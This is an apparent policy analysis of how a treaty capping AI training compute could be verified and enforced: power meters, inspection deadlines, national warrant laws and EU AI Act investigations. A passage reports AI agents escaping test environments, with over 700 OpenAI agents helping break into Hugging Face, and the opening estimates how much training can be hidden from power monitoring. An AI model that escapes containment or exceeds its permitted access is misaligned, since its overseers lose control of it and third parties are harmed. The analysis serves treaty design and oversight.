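The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the upper limit on hidden work was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format. That figure combines the worst case for every uncertainty, and it may be that no real schedule could reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that could hide at least 41 per cent. With several extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

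If the same percentages applied to the 4,000 H100s, hiding 41 per cent would allow a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a week, no slower than an open one. At 5.9 per cent, the run would take about seven weeks. Power readings can therefore support a suspicion, but a record that shows nothing suspicious should not alone clear a suspect.

#### Taps and protected chips

Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange so inspectors could check it against what the company declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking. The gateway is still a schematic design, and it would not help find undeclared chips.

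According to Baker and colleagues, security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but insecure chips might need replacing. An intermediate option is to fit a secure processor alongside each chip, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes the broader FlexHEG framework as at an early design stage. It also warns that training and ordinary use may become harder to tell apart as AI systems change, which would weaken most of the detectors described here.

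| Evidence | How ready it is | Could a council see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Usable now, with large gaps for older chips | Yes, apart from commercial details |
| Satellite images | Usable now for large sites | Yes, though governments may hide how sharp their own are |
| Electricity records | Usable where the utility cooperates | Yes, if the host releases them |
| External power meters and probes | Tested in simulation and on one chip | Yes, because the treaty's staff would own them |
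| Readings from the chips | Tested, but a company could falsify them | Yes |
| Network taps | Designs | Only the results, because the traffic contains secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Programmes could start now | A summary that protects the person |
| Intercepts and spies | In use | Seldom without endangering the source |

### Whether a vote can come in time

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. A 10²⁴ FLOP run therefore needs about 700,000 chip-hours, and how long it takes depends on how many chips it uses. The table gives the latest point in the run at which an accuser could request an inspection and have inspectors arrive before the run ends.

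| Chips | Length of the run | AI drafts, if the council agrees at once (24 hours) | Chemical rule, declared site (39 hours) | Chemical rule, undeclared site (120 hours) | Test-ban rule (6 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Almost 5 years | Almost 5 years | Almost 5 years | Almost 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 28 days | 28 days | 24 days | 23 days |
| 4,000 | 7.3 days | 6.3 days | 5.7 days | 2.3 days | 1.3 days |
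| 10,000 | 3 days | 46 hours | 31 hours | Too late | Too late |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The column for the AI drafts shows the best case, because neither draft sets a deadline for the vote. If the accuser first had to wait the full five days for clarification, the process under the drafts would take as long as it does under the test-ban treaty.

Someone also has to notice the run before inspectors can be sent. Suppose a power meter at the data centre with 4,000 chips triggers an alarm after a day, and another state requests an inspection immediately. If everyone met their deadlines, inspectors would arrive when the run was 36 per cent complete under the chemical rule for declared sites, and 96 per cent complete under the test-ban rule.

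A run on 100,000 chips would finish before a council could vote on it. The chemical weapons council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, which is longer than the whole run. A site that large is also the easiest to find and the most worthwhile to monitor permanently, so a treaty should have automatic safeguards there and keep votes for smaller sites and disputes about what the monitors recorded.

Time is short largely because of where the threshold is set. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that cap training compute, at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 292 days, long enough for any of these procedures. A higher cap would also permit much more powerful models, so negotiators should not raise it just to give the council more time. Scher and colleagues propose a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing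 model. The 4,000 chips could pass that limit in 17.5 hours, before inspectors would arrive under any procedure in the table.

#### After the run has finished

A late inspection can still be useful. Inspectors might find the finished model, training records that the company has not deleted, or thousands of chip-hours that no declared job explains. They could also interview the engineers. Together, this evidence might be enough for the council to conclude that a violation occurred and for governments to impose sanctions.

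Inspectors could not be sure of finding every copy of the model. A 100-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send elsewhere in under three minutes. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, that a treaty which detects a run only at this stage "provides information, not a warning".

### What could happen before the vote

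The least burdensome precaution is to preserve the company's logs. An order to preserve them would alert the company to the suspicion, so the treaty should require every large data centre to keep its logs at all times. The company could also send the secretariat a daily digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that doesn't reveal their contents but would no longer match the logs if anyone altered them. If the suspicion turns out to be false, the company has lost only some storage space and staff time. This method cannot correct a log that was false when the company wrote it, so inspectors would also want readings from their own meters.

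Watching or sealing part of the site needs more authority, because foreign officials or local police would have to control what leaves it. The treaty could let the director-general order this as soon as a request arrives, and the host country's law would have to require the company to comply. Officials could record how much data left over the network without reading it, although an unusually large transfer might be an innocent backup. A false suspicion would cause embarrassment and perhaps some lost business, so the order should expire if the council does not approve an inspection.

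Limiting the connections between chips would interfere with training more than with customer service. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough for sending text answers but not for training across groups. The 4,000 chips would form about 31 groups. Any one group would need 228 days for a 10²⁴ FLOP run, while all of them could keep serving customers. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, but engineers would have to install and test the equipment before a dispute began. The limit could also slow an honest company whose models need more than 128 chips.

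Pausing the suspected workload is the surest way to gain time, but also the most open to abuse. Stopping all 4,000 chips for three days would lose 288,000 chip-hours, worth about $576,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The damage to an innocent company could be much greater, because it would lose customers while its service was down. A guilty company could save its half-trained model and continue later, so a pause might harm an innocent company more than a guilty one.

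For that reason, neither the accuser nor the director-general should be able to order a pause alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. A treaty could let a small panel of council members order a pause of up to 72 hours when the site's own monitors support the suspicion, with compensation if inspectors find nothing. Even a panel might be too slow at sites with 100,000 chips. The pause would then have to be automatic, triggered only when several independent monitors give the same alarm, so that one faulty meter could not shut down the site.

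### What an inspector has to see

The most direct way to check a workload is to inspect the training code, the data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). But anyone who copies the weights has effectively copied the model, and the code may show a competitor how to train a better one. Trade-secret law may discourage an inspector from misusing this information, but it cannot undo disclosure to a foreign government. If the building also handles intelligence or military work, even the timing of the jobs could be sensitive.

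Inspectors can learn a good deal from a simpler record, a list of the jobs a company's chips have run. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the company uses this list to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. The 4,000 chips provide 2.88 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the company would have to account for at least 76 per cent of that total to rule out a run of 700,000 chip-hours. Over a year, it would have to account for 98 per cent, because small gaps could add up to a complete run. Inspectors who check more often can therefore accept less complete records.

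A company could lie in its list of jobs, so inspectors would re-run a random sample and compare the results. If all the jobs were the same length and 24 per cent of a month's entries were false, ten re-runs would very probably include a false one, by the same arithmetic as for servers chosen at random. If only 2 per cent were false, inspectors would need 149 re-runs for a 95 per cent chance of including one. These figures assume that re-running a false entry always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

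The re-runs would take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything. The company's code and data would go in, and inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call building this "a tall order", because its chips, software and guards would have to satisfy both American and Chinese security experts. They suggest that, until one exists, physical inspections can often make up for the missing technology. Inspections would help get a treaty started, but they would expose the most secrets early on, when trust between the parties is lowest.

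Cryptographic attestation would avoid some of this exposure. A protected part of the chip would sign a record of each job, and inspectors would check the signature without reading the code. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing anything else. Both methods are better at showing that a declared job took place than that no other job did, and inspectors would need to know both. Neither is yet secure enough to rely on. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government, and Kimpson and colleagues note that a company could pass some proofs with little effort by using a "hollow" model.

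### Whether better monitoring means better spying

In his August 2026 article, Daley argues that progress on verification can make a treaty harder to agree on. He imagines the United States and China requiring each other to declare and monitor large training runs. The same records that show compliance could also show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing network is, and how quickly the country could mobilise it in a crisis. With better AI tools, a rival would be able to infer more of this from the same data. A government would also have to worry about what its rival could learn from stored records ten years later.

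Fear of spying leads a government to release less data, which gives its rival more doubts about compliance. Politicians who dislike the treaty can cite those doubts to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. Daley takes part of this argument from Coe and Vaynman, whose model produces the same conflict between transparency and security. He adds that no instrument can determine how much doubt is acceptable, because that is a political decision.

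Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should keep the answer about compliance separate from everything else and let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He thinks this has not yet been shown to work against a hostile state. He wants independent experts to test how much information each method leaks, including when an analyst asks repeated questions or combines several sources.

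Researchers who develop privacy-preserving methods have an answer to Daley, though most were not writing in reply to him. They would limit what the monitors collect. Rahman and Tajdari use nine simple readings from each chip and need no access to weights, code or training data. Baker and colleagues would monitor only large-scale computing and analyse the sensitive records on machines that both sides had secured. Under these designs, the host would not have to rely on an inspector's promise to ignore what he had seen.

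The power studies offer evidence for both positions. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements of this kind to recover the structure and weights of models, and even to reconstruct users' text. That supports Daley's fear about devices that seem harmless. But detecting training needs far less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million readings a second, and their detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer. In the simulations, a building meter needed only two readings a second. A treaty could specify a meter too slow to capture the finer signals, and the host's engineers could take a spare one apart to check its speed.

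A slow meter would still show when a laboratory was training and for how long. If it sent only an alarm, the rival would learn less, but inspectors would have no readings to check if an informant came forward a month later. One compromise would be to store the readings at the site for a year, in a sealed device that the host and the secretariat could open only together. A host that refused to open it would be withholding evidence about a particular date, which is harder to excuse than keeping foreigners out of the building.

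The parties would have to settle such details before they trusted the results, which could take a long time. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades preparing the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI companies and governments could shorten the process by testing meters and re-runs in a few volunteer data centres now, and by giving independent teams the readings to see what secrets they can extract.

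## When the suspected site belongs to a company

A council vote binds only governments. In the running case, the host state owes the treaty organisation access to the data centre, but the company that owns the 4,000 chips is not a party to the treaty. Its guards may turn the inspectors away until the host's own law requires them to let the inspectors in. Governments that joined the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties wrote laws for this purpose, and those laws differ a good deal in how easily inspectors can gain access.

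### What a judge has to find

The United States implements the Chemical Weapons Convention through a 1998 act, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which can be withheld "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, they can ask a judge for a warrant. Officials don't need to suspect a violation to get a warrant for a routine inspection. The judge must issue one promptly if they swear that the convention covers the plant and that the choice of site followed the rules. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, so officials must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law or is breaking it. They must also give the judge whatever evidence the accusing state has supplied.

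Under the chemical rule, an accuser does not have to persuade the council of anything, but it may still have to persuade an American magistrate. This restores a test that the negotiators in Geneva had left out. An accuser that withheld its intercepts could get past the council and then fail in court. Lawyers for the accused government would also be the ones presenting the accuser's case, and they might not try very hard.

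At this stage, the judge normally hears only the government, not the company. But officials must notify the company before they seek the warrant, and the act sets no deadline for the judge to rule on a challenge inspection. Each day of waiting would let the training continue and give the company more time to delete its logs.

For declared sites, a compute treaty could avoid most of this by relying on routine visits. The data centre in the running case is declared, so under a law like the American one, inspectors could get a routine warrant without any evidence against the company. Congress could also make consent to inspections a condition of buying AI chips or selling to the government. It would then have to leave out of the compute act a clause found in the chemical weapons act, which forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right in return for a contract or benefit.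 Even without that clause, companies might challenge the condition in court.

Australia sets a lower standard for a warrant. Under the Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (1994), as first passed, a magistrate may issue one if entry is "reasonably necessary" to carry out the challenge inspection. Officials do not have to show that a violation is likely. An Australian inspector enters with the international team and may use reasonable force. The Australian Government's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Act 1998* (1998) has the same test, but also requires a national inspector to apply for a warrant "as soon as possible" if the occupier refuses entry, so a government could not protect a company simply by failing to apply.

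The Niue Assembly's *Nuclear Test Ban Act 2014* is the best model of the four, although Niue, a small Pacific state, is unlikely to host a suspected training run. Before issuing a warrant, a judge must find reasonable grounds to believe that the place lies inside the inspection area and that the inspectors need to enter it. The application includes a copy of the inspectors' mandate, so the judge can check that they have the right building without ruling on the accusation, which is left to the council. If waiting for a warrant would create a real risk of frustrating the inspection, officials can take the inspectors in without one.

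Niue's act also covers interviews. People must answer questions even if their answers incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them except in a case about false statements. Such a rule would give an engineer who had worked on a prohibited run less reason to lie.

| Law | What the judge must find | Entry without consent or a warrant | The government's own power to refuse |
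|---|---|---|---|
| United States, chemical weapons | Probable cause to believe there is a violation | No | The president may refuse on national security grounds |
| Australia, chemical weapons | Entry is reasonably necessary | No | The minister "may" declare the inspection, which leaves some discretion |
| Australia, test ban | Entry is reasonably necessary | No | The minister has the same discretion |
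| Niue, test ban | It is the right place, and entry is necessary | Yes, in urgent cases | None in the act |

Australia's chemical weapons act says ministers "may" use its powers, but it limits their discretion by requiring anyone who uses those powers to have regard to Australia's obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### A president who can refuse

In the United States, inspectors may be refused entry even with a warrant. The U.S. Code lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The section opens by referring to the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but it does not require the president to consult anyone or to offer the inspectors an alternative. The president alone can therefore block a chemical inspection in the United States, while the council needs 31 votes to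 stop one.

No president has had to use this power against a challenge inspection, since no state has ever requested one. The power would matter far more in a compute treaty. Most chemical plants have little to do with national security, so the exception covers few of them. But a president could claim that foreign inspectors at almost any leading AI data centre might threaten national security, and would often be right. China would presumably pass a similar law. The council's voting rule would then apply only to inspections that the two countries did not object to.

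The best argument for tolerating the exception is that it exists only in American law. A state normally cannot use its own statutes to excuse breaching a treaty, and managed access does not permit a flat refusal. If the United States used the exception to refuse access, it would therefore be openly in breach, whereas a veto under Scher and colleagues' draft would be lawful.

Other governments might do little more than object, because they would depend so heavily on American chips and models. Even occasional refusals would weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, the chance of catching a violation was 56 per cent under the three-quarters stopping vote. If judges granted 80 per cent of warrants and presidents allowed half of the inspections, that would fall to 22 per cent, barely enough to deter a government facing a penalty four times its possible gain. A compute treaty with this exception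 would still have some force against smaller states, but it would come close to giving the United States and China each a veto over inspections on its own territory.

A president could also obstruct an inspection by rejecting inspectors one at a time, which would attract less attention than refusing the inspection outright. The U.S. Code lets the president object to individual inspectors, and no court may review the objection. One ground for objecting is a risk to the country's "economic well-being", which almost anyone who knows enough about AI to be useful could be said to pose. Agreeing on a list of inspectors in advance, as under the IAEA's protocol, would prevent this.

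The United States probably wouldn't ratify a treaty that had no national security exception, but a narrower exception might be acceptable. The host could withhold particular rooms or machines, but would have 24 hours to offer other evidence, such as sealed meter readings. If it offered nothing, the company would have to switch the chips off, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes for sites that its agency cannot verify. National law would also have to impose that duty, or the company could ignore it. Each party should have to pass its implementing law before the treaty lets it import AI chips, so that the other parties can see any presidential exception before a dispute arises.

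### One company, three countries

So far the company and its chips have been in the same country. Suppose instead that an American company owns the data centre, which is in Australia, and has rented all 4,000 chips to a customer in Singapore. The accuser believes the customer's engineers are training a prohibited model. All three countries have joined the treaty.

If the treaty followed the chemical convention, the request would name Australia, because the site is on its territory. But the Australian government might know nothing about the run. The Singaporean customer might have lied about its work, the American company might have known and kept quiet, or Australian officials might have ignored a warning. It would be fairer if a request named only the site and left the question of blame until the inspectors had reported. It would probably also be faster, because a government that has not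 yet been accused has less to lose by letting inspectors in.

Prosecutors could follow the engineers across borders more easily than inspectors could. The Australian Government's chemical weapons act applies to Australian citizens abroad, and Niue's test-ban act applies to its residents abroad. With a similar law, Singapore could prosecute its own engineers for a run on chips in Australia. But the inspection powers in these acts cover only places inside the country, and the evidence in this case would be in three countries:

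| State | What it controls | What inspectors would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The building, the chips and the power supply | Entry, and an order to preserve the machines |
| United States | The company's managers and its customer accounts | Records showing who rented the chips and when |
| Singapore | The customer's engineers and its copy of the code | Interviews and documents |

Even if Australia admitted the inspectors within hours, they might learn little. If the customer had encrypted its work, they would see that 4,000 chips were running but not what the chips were computing. They would then need the account records, which an American president could withhold on national security grounds even though the site was in Australia.

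Inspectors who get into a company's building may still not get the information they need, as a recent European case shows. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, made an unannounced inspection in Ireland as part of a subsidy investigation into the online marketplace Temu. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information, including requests about its IT systems and particular business records. The inspection lasted four days, slightly longer than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

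Three separate requests to three governments would be much too slow for a run that takes a week. One council decision should authorise the inspectors to enter the site and to demand the related records wherever the company keeps them. Better still, each host's law could require a data centre to keep a copy of its customer and job records in the building, so that the inspectors could read them under the same warrant that let them enter.

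Recusal also becomes harder. Australia and the United States should both stay out of the vote, for reasons given earlier, and so should the accuser. Singapore has at least as strong an interest in the result. If all four sat on a council of 15 and recused themselves, eleven members would vote. Suppose stopping an inspection normally takes ten votes, so any six of the fifteen can force one. If the threshold stayed at ten, any two of the eleven could force an inspection. Lowering it to eight would raise that number to four, which is much closer to the original balance.

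The council may not know who the customer is when it votes. The company could tell the secretariat in confidence, but asking Singapore to leave the room would warn its government, and perhaps the engineers. It would be better to exclude only the states whose connection is already known. One extra vote for the suspect will seldom change the result on a council of 15, but a warning could leave the inspectors with no evidence.

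### Brussels questions the laboratories

The European Union began enforcing rules against the largest AI companies in August 2026, and its experience is the closest precedent so far for an international authority investigating them. Until then it had to rely on the companies' goodwill, which varied. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had held "four to five meetings" with the Commission about its Mythos model, but they had not reached the stage of discussing access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

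On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers over the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the powers apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

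The Commission used these powers within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets, one about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale, and the other about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name any recipients at first but later identified OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

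The companies answered, and the AI Office was still studying the answers in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their AI agents had escaped from test environments, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents had helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

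| Step | Who could start it | Access | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5 Cyber | The company | Offered, with the details still under discussion | Yes |
| Talks about Anthropic's Mythos | Either side | None agreed at the time of the report | Yes |
| Requests for information in August | The Commission | Written answers and documents | Only at the risk of a fine |
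| Questions about incidents in November | The Commission | Written answers requested | The Commission could open an investigation |
| An evaluation by the AI Office, if the answers fall short | The Commission | The model itself | Only at the risk of a fine |

The European Commission did not need an accusing government or a council vote to begin, which puts it closer to the IAEA's staff than to either of the councils designed in Geneva. But under Article 91, its request to a company must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and a deadline. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, and the Commission calls such technical dialogues "a first tool of choice". This process is a sensible way to improve a company's safety practices, but it gives advance notice to a company that is hiding something.

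More than two months passed between the first requests and the questions about particular incidents. Even if the company had started a prohibited run on the 4,000 chips after the letter arrived, the run would have finished within the first two weeks. Written questions are therefore a poor substitute for an inspection when the violation is short, though they could later help establish who was responsible.

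The Commission has also had trouble finding out what happened. Companies must report serious incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she told ECO that the Commission had no overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. Under a compute treaty, a company may likewise deny a training run sincerely but wrongly, and the host state will then pass the denial on to the council in good faith. An inspection is therefore still needed even when a company's reputation for honesty gives reason to expect cooperation.

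#### Models that are not yet for sale

The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The companies could still contest this in court.

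Even on the Commission's reading, the power applies too late for the running example. A model in training has usually not affected any market yet, and a compute treaty exists to stop the training run before it does. The national laws implementing the treaty would have to regulate the use of the chips, so that a host state could act against a run even if the company never meant to sell the model.

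The same limit affects penalties. Three per cent of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million. That would matter to its owners, although a leading model might be worth more. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) explains. Both threats work because the companies want European customers, so they would do much less to deter a company training a secret model for its own government's use.

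### When the government needs the company

Almost every step in a national inspection law gives the government a chance to help a company it depends on. The government may use the company's models in its armed forces, or fear that a rival will overtake it if the training run stops. Officials could then be slow to ask for a warrant, or present the evidence badly. Under the 1999 executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department seeks the warrants for the facilities it regulates, and federal agencies may help private sites prepare for inspections. Preparation protects legitimate secrets, but a guilty company could also use it to learn what to hide.

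The Decoder points out that Europe has no frontier AI companies of its own, so the European Commission has less reason to protect the companies it is questioning. That makes it a more credible investigator in that respect, but an American company may suspect that a regulator with no national champion wants to slow down the current leaders. The same suspicion would arise in a treaty council where most members had no large AI company.

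Australia's duty to seek a warrant "as soon as possible" is a good start against stalling by officials. A compute treaty could add a six-hour deadline and let the secretariat's own lawyer appear before the judge, where the lawyer could step in if the government presented the case half-heartedly. The secretariat should also publish how long each host took to obtain a warrant, so the other parties could see a pattern of delay without having to prove a motive.

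Removing the government's discretion to refuse inspections increases the risk of theft, because the government can no longer turn away inspectors it suspects of coming to steal company secrets. The American chemical weapons act adds safeguards to the inspectors' ordinary duties of confidence. It requires an FBI agent to accompany almost every inspection team, forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad, and bars inspectors from seeing research, pricing and sales data unless the convention requires access to them.

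Not all of this would suit a data centre. A company could call its training code "research data", and inspectors would spend their 84 hours disputing that classification. A rule that kept copied logs and models inside the host country would be easier to accept, provided the inspectors could use their own equipment there. A minor American provision, which bars environmental and workplace safety officials from joining the visit, is worth copying unchanged. A company would admit treaty inspectors more readily if it knew that tax or copyright authorities would not come with them.

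### Protecting the company's secrets

The people most likely to learn a company's secrets may be beyond the reach of laws that would imprison an inspector for selling them. Australia's 1994 act provides for up to two years in prison for leaks by Australian officials, national inspectors and consultants. Its secrecy section does not list the international inspectors, who receive immunities under separate regulations. A compute treaty should require the director-general to lift an inspector's immunity when there is good evidence of a leak, and should require each party to make such leaks a crime for its own citizens.

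The United States relies on sanctions instead. If a court holds the government liable for an inspector's theft or other wrong, the U.S. Code imposes at least ten years of sanctions on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly helped disclose business secrets. A foreign government that helped faces at least five years of sanctions, including a ban on American arms sales, although the president may waive them. An inspector who leaks secrets is also denied a visa, as are the inspector's spouse and minor children.

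These penalties depend on proving a leak, which would be difficult in AI. Using a stolen chemical process may require a recognisable plant, but a training method can be a few sentences that an inspector remembers, and a rival can claim to have thought of it independently. American courts may consider whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. Such timing is weak evidence in a field where companies publish some of their methods and hire each other's staff.

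#### Who may inspect, and where they may work next

The chemical convention bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. In the three-country case, a treaty could also bar citizens of the company's and the customer's home states. But if Americans and Chinese could not inspect any site connected with an American or Chinese company, the organisation would lose many of the people who understand large training runs. It would have to train engineers from other countries years in advance and pay them well enough to stay.

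Nationality is only a rough guide to loyalty. A Canadian inspector who soon joins a rival laboratory may be a greater risk than an American civil servant who never leaves the agency. Banning inspectors from working for AI companies for two years after an inspection would address this risk more directly, since many training methods would lose much of their value in that time. The organisation should pay inspectors during the ban, or few good engineers will apply. It would still have no way to police what inspectors say in private conversations.

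Companies should also be able to exclude the accuser's observer from all or part of a site, as the occupier can under both Australian acts. This is reasonable because the inspectors remain free to work. The council should not treat an exclusion as a sign of guilt.

#### A hearing, but no vote

A company knows its own machines better than the council does and may be able to explain a suspicious reading in ten minutes, so it should have a right to speak. It should not have a vote, for the same reason that the host should not, and it should not be allowed to delay the decision by asking for more time to prepare.

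It would be most useful to hear the company before any suspicion arises. The American government negotiates facility agreements with the OPCW for many chemical plants. Each agreement lists the areas, computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine. The U.S. Code lets owners take part in the preparations and normally watch the negotiations. A few hundred large data centres could each have such an agreement. These agreements should not copy the American rule that an agreement can never limit the owner's right to refuse consent, because much of the time saved by agreeing terms in advance would then be lost.

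When an inspection begins, the company could have two chances to respond. Once the inspectors had secured the logs, its engineers would have perhaps three hours to say which racks held unrelated customers' work. After the visit, they would comment on the draft report before it went to the council. This would let the inspectors correct an honest mistake without taking the company's word for everything.

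#### Who pays if a secret gets out

Compensation gives an innocent company a reason to cooperate, and American and Australian law treat it differently. The Australian government pays when careless operation damages electronic equipment, but under its chemical weapons act, Australia is not liable for what the OPCW's inspectors do. In the United States, a company can sue the government if an inspector takes the company's secrets. The company must first make a plausible case that someone took or disclosed the information without permission. The government must then disprove the claim, and it cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects states from lawsuits.

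This is generous, because leaks are hard to prove. But the company must give a year's notice before it files a claim for taken property, while the government seeks redress through diplomacy. An AI company could lose its lead in that time. The rule also gives the host government a financial reason to keep inspectors out, because the government pays first and then has to recover the money from the inspector or the inspector's country.

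A common fund would remove that incentive. A levy of $10 a year on each of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips would raise about $200 million, most of it from the companies that the fund protects. The fund could compensate a company for interrupted service within weeks and make a first payment on a plausible claim of theft. It would not cover the full value of a leading model, so a company would still have to sue for that. The accuser should pay into the fund only if the council later finds that it acted in bad faith.

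#### What courts should review

Under Niue's test, the judge would check that the mandate was genuine, that it covered this building and that the planned search stayed within it. A duty judge could do this in an hour or two while the inspectors were travelling. The judge would not examine the whole accusation, because that would repeat the council's work with less information about foreign intelligence and no responsibility for the treaty. Approving the search without examining anything would make the judge's role a formality, and in some countries would be unconstitutional.

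American courts might insist on probable cause for a challenge inspection, whatever the treaty's terms. The treaty organisation could give the judge readings from the site's own meters as evidence. For undeclared sites without meters, the accuser would have to decide how much of its intelligence to risk revealing, and some inspections would not go ahead as a result.

Disputes over secrets need a different reviewer, because no company would trust a rival state's courts and few accusers would trust the host state's. A standing panel of three, chosen in advance from countries unconnected with the case, could rule on these disputes while the inspection continued. If the company claimed that a file was irrelevant, the inspectors would seal it and work elsewhere. The panel would have 12 hours to decide whether they could open it, so the company could not use the dispute to delay the inspection.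 If the company lost, it could still claim compensation later.
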